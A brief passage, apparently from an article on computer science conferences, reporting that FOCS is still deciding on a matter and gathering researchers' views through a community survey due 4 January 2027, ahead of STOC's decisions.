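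FOCS, another large conference in the field, is still deciding what to do. *FOCS community survey* (Rabani, Canetti and Servedio, 2026) asks researchers for their views and proposals by 4 January 2027, four weeks before STOC announces its decisions.
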